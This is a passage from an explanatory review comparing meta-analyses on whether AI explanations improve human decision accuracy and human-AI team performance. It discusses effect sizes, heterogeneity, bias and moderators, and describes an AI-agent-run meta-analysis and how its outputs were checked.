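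For a designer with a new dataset, the prediction interval is the more useful of the two. If scores vary by 10 points between people, it runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7. On the same assumptions, explanations would have about a 59% chance of helping in the new setting.

### Explanations compared with predictions alone

Schemmer and colleagues identified 393 articles by February 2022 and kept nine. They included only experiments that measured accuracy on classification tasks and assigned different people to each condition. Only six articles provided usable figures both for people who saw just the AI's predictions and for people who also saw explanations, which gave 11 comparisons with 999 people. Explanations had an average effect on accuracy of 0.07, which was not significant (p = 0.53).

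With so little data, the estimate of τ² is also very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.54, so true effects could vary by anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations.

Some of the figures behind the average are doubtful too. Many papers did not state standard deviations, so two researchers read them off charts. The diabetes experiment has the largest effect in the analysis, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, yet Schemmer and colleagues describe the experiment as finding no significant difference. The COMPAS figure has a similar problem in the opposite direction. The analysis also counted confidence scores as explanations in two of the 11 comparisons, but leaving those two out would raise the average only to about 0.09 (a rough calculation from the published weights).

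Haag had much more data by 2026. His meta-analysis covers 27 articles, and its comparison of AI advice with and without explanations includes 68 effects and 7,706 participants. Adding explanations had a small but statistically significant average effect of 0.09 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, p = 0.02). Compared with no help, predictions and explanations together had an average effect of 0.52. If the two sets of studies were alike, explanations would account for about a sixth of the total gain.

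The two analyses share studies, so the agreement between their averages, 0.07 and 0.09, is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Where a paper lacked an exact standard deviation, Haag used the 2022 team's figures, so some of the same values read from charts may affect both averages.

Haag reports an I² of 50% but no prediction interval. The published figures imply a τ of roughly 0.2, which gives a prediction interval of about −0.3 to 0.5. On that estimate, explanations would make decisions worse in about a third of new settings.

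Five of the 68 comparisons were unusually far from the average. Without them, the average effect was 0.10 and I² fell to 15%, so Haag concludes that a few influential conditions caused most of the variation. This may be right, but removing the most extreme results from any collection makes the rest more alike. About three of 68 results would be that far out by chance. If the other two came from settings where explanations are unusually helpful or harmful, a designer would want to know about them.

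Haag's analysis covers only tasks in which people choose between options, so it cannot show whether explanations work differently when people estimate a value on a continuous scale, such as a price or a probability. It also excludes experiments in which people predicted the AI's output or saw explanations only after answering. Some of the AI-only groups also saw the AI's confidence, which may have made the measured explanation effect smaller. The 2022 analysis instead grouped confidence scores with explanations.

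### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each experiment with a standard tool for judging randomised trials. The most common problem was a failure to explain how people were assigned to groups or to check that the groups were similar at the start. Other experiments excluded many participants after assigning them. Of the 33 experiments, 17 had a low risk of bias, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

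| Risk of bias | Explanation effect, compared with AI-only |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The differences were significant (p = 0.02). When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the average fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). He takes this as a sign that the true effect of explanations is even smaller than the pooled estimate.

The pattern is a good reason to distrust large gains from poorly reported experiments, but it barely changes the average. A drop from 0.09 to 0.07 matters little in practice, even though it moves the p-value across the usual threshold. The high-risk group also contains only four experiments, which may differ from the others in more than their methods. When Haag compared people given predictions and explanations with unaided people, the low-risk studies reported the larger gain (0.62 compared with 0.37),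 though this difference was not significant.

The result in the middle row of the table is less certain than the others. The published p-value is 0.02, but the published confidence interval includes zero, so one of them must be wrong.

### Whether the explanation technique matters

Haag also grouped the 68 comparisons by type of explanation and found that the size of the effect did not differ significantly between types (p = 0.49). An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 papers and also found no significant difference.

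| Explanation type | Effect in the 2024 version | Effect in the 2026 version | 95% confidence interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The overall average effect was 0.09 in both 2024 and 2026, but the ranking of the techniques changed. Feature attribution moved from last to first, and in 2026 it was the only technique with a significant effect of its own.

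The techniques may still differ in their effects despite the null result. The estimated difference in 2026 was 0.13 standard deviations in favour of feature attribution over counterfactuals, with a margin of error of about 0.25. Feature attribution could therefore be better by almost 0.4 standard deviations, which is four times the average explanation effect, or counterfactuals could be slightly better.

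The categories are also broad. Feature attribution includes both a heatmap over a photograph and a list of weights beside a loan application. Haag put anchors in the same category as counterfactuals, reasoning that anchors describe changes that do not affect the prediction and counterfactuals describe changes that reverse it. The anchor rules shown to participants in the Census and COMPAS experiment therefore count towards the counterfactual average. If anchors and counterfactuals affect decisions differently, that average describes neither well.

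Even precise averages could hide a difference that matters, as in this invented example.

| Technique | Effect on task A | Effect on task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Similar cases | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

A moderator test would correctly find no difference between the averages, even though choosing the right technique for either task would improve the result by 0.4 standard deviations. Haag favours a similar account based on cognitive fit theory. The pooled results are consistent with this account but do not test it, because the analysis did not classify explanations by how well they fitted their tasks.

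### People with AI help compared with people alone

The other two meta-analyses ask a broader question. They measure human augmentation and human-AI synergy, whether or not the AI explained its output.

Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled study, published in 2024, covers 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with traditional AI. A second, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and had grown to 1,955 effects from 420 papers by 26 October 2026.

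| | 2024 | *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| I², augmentation | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| I², synergy | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| Effects used for synergy | 370 | 171 |

AI helped people do better than they did alone, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The two analyses share almost no studies and cover different generations of AI, so their matching averages are a real replication.

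The averages predict little about any one application. The τ² values that Vaccaro and colleagues reported for the 2024 data imply approximate prediction intervals of −0.6 to 1.9 for augmentation and −2.4 to 1.9 for synergy. People would do worse with AI than without it in about one new setting in six, and people and AI together would outperform either alone in about four in ten. Rejecting human-AI teams because average synergy is negative would therefore often be a mistake for a company.

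Both analyses also found that smaller experiments tended to report more augmentation. This can happen when researchers mainly publish the small experiments that succeed, which would make the average too high. A method that estimates how many studies are missing found none in *AutoAnalysis*, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that some could still be missing.

### Data and answers as moderators

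The type of data appears to matter in three of the four analyses. Schemmer and colleagues found that, compared with no AI help, AI advice with explanations improved people's decisions about text by 0.72 standard deviations, but decisions about tabular data by only 0.01. They suggested that text might be more intuitive for people.

The eight comparisons with tabular data came from just two articles. Seven were about whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and their effects ranged from −0.45 to 0.08. The eighth used Census data and had an effect of 0.78, higher than the average for text. "Tabular data" in this analysis therefore mostly means criminal records, where the AI had little advantage over people. Schemmer and colleagues list the small number of articles among their limitations.

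The 11 comparisons with groups that had AI help but no explanations isolate the effect of the explanation, and they show no sign of an advantage for text. With the published weights, the average effect of explanations was about 0.08 for tables and −0.03 for text, though all the text results came from one article on toxic comments.

In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, data type was a significant moderator, but text no longer showed the most augmentation. Augmentation was 0.41 for text, 0.84 for numbers and 0.52 for tasks with several types of data, which probably include most profiles of defendants and borrowers.

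Vaccaro and colleagues also grouped the effects by the kind of answer people gave. The last column of the table roughly estimates how far the AI alone was ahead of people alone, by subtracting the average gain over the AI from the average gain over people.

| Answer | Effects | Augmentation | Synergy | AI's lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 24 | 0.91 | −0.81 | 1.7 |
| One of two options | 132 | 0.56 | −0.53 | 0.7 |
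| One of several categories | 180 | 0.70 | 0.11 | −0.2 |
| Open response | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.5 |

The AI's lead over people, rather than the kind of answer, may explain why the two seem to work badly together when the answer is a number. Synergy falls steadily as that lead grows. When an AI is far ahead of people, almost any human change to its answer makes things worse. Across the whole 2024 dataset, synergy was −0.54 when the AI was better alone and 0.46 when people were. The types of data follow nearly the same pattern. Synergy was lowest for numerical data, at −1.08, where the AI was ahead by about 1.9 standard deviations.

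In *AutoAnalysis*, augmentation again varied with the type of data (p = 0.003) and the type of output (p < 0.001). Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. People gained more when the AI alone outperformed them, and when they divided the work with it.

All these results concern AI help as a whole. None of the four meta-analyses tested whether the explanation effect, measured against an AI-only group, depends on the type of data or the form of the answer, two of the three factors that Alufaisan and colleagues named in 2021. To test them, a meta-analysis would need experiments with an AI-only group for each type of data and each form of answer, and few such experiments exist outside classification.

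### Why the analyses seem to disagree about explanations

In the 2024 data, explanations made almost no difference to augmentation, which was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on the type of task and the division of work. But *AutoAnalysis* found significantly more augmentation when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

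Only two of the four analyses, by Schemmer and colleagues and by Haag, pooled randomised comparisons between people given AI help with explanations and people given AI help without them. The other two measured every condition against unaided people, then compared the gains in conditions with and without explanations. Some experiments contributed both kinds of condition, but many contributed only one, so this comparison is largely between different studies.

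A moderator analysis can show a difference between experiments with and without explanations even if explanations have no effect. Suppose AI help improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations for crowdworkers and 0.7 for everyone else, whether or not it comes with explanations. If crowdworkers take part in a quarter of the experiments with explanations and three quarters of those without, average augmentation will be 0.6 with explanations and 0.4 without. The analysis would show a difference of 0.2, caused entirely by the mix of participants.

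Something similar may have happened in *AutoAnalysis*, where crowdworkers did gain less. Systems that explain their answers may also be more common in tasks where the AI far outperforms people. Vaccaro and colleagues say that these characteristics overlap and that separate regressions cannot isolate each one's contribution. They describe the moderator results as exploratory and call for controlled experiments.

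The analysis also did not correct for the number of moderators tested, but this matters less for explanations, because their p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after even a strict correction for 25 tests. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the association, but such a correction would not account for differences between the studies.

The AI systems also differ. The 2024 data came mostly from systems that classify or predict, and Haag looked for explanations such as feature weights, counterfactuals and similar cases. *AutoAnalysis* excludes simple predictive models and simulated AI. A language model's explanation can add new facts, so it might well help more than a chart of weights. The outcomes differ too. *AutoAnalysis* combines gains in accuracy, speed and creative quality, so an explanation that helps someone write a better report more quickly would count as augmentation, even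 if it did not help anyone notice a wrong answer.

The older null result is also less certain than the similar averages suggest. If the two groups of conditions were independent, the difference between 0.62 and 0.65 would have a margin of error of about 0.17. The 2024 data would then be compatible with explanations adding as much as 0.14 standard deviations. Haag's gain of 0.09 falls within that range, so the two analyses do not conflict. *AutoAnalysis* need not conflict with them either, since it may have detected a benefit specific to generative AI, a difference between the studies, or both.

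### Meta-analysis by AI agents

AI agents carried out nearly every step of *AutoAnalysis*. GPT-6.1 Sol screened 15,495 records by title and abstract and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full papers, decided which were eligible and extracted the results. The system repeats the process on a schedule and follows citations to and from the papers it has included, so its estimates will change as new studies appear.

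Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different family, check another 30. The second model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. Most importantly for the pooled averages, it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but up to about 10% of all papers could still contain errors, and even that limit assumes the checker would have noticed them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar mistakes. They call their checks a sanity check and want larger independent audits, including of how the agents coded the moderators.

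The coding of moderators matters most for the result on explanations, because whether a chatbot "provided an explanation" is often a matter of judgement, whereas a checker can look up a standard deviation in a table. Random mistakes by a coding agent would usually make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was. But if the agent tended to see explanations in longer and more helpful answers, that bias could create a difference by itself.

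A smaller analysis could answer the question more directly. It would include only experiments that randomly assigned people to see a generative AI's answer with or without an explanation, and would report a prediction interval for the difference. There may not be many such experiments yet.
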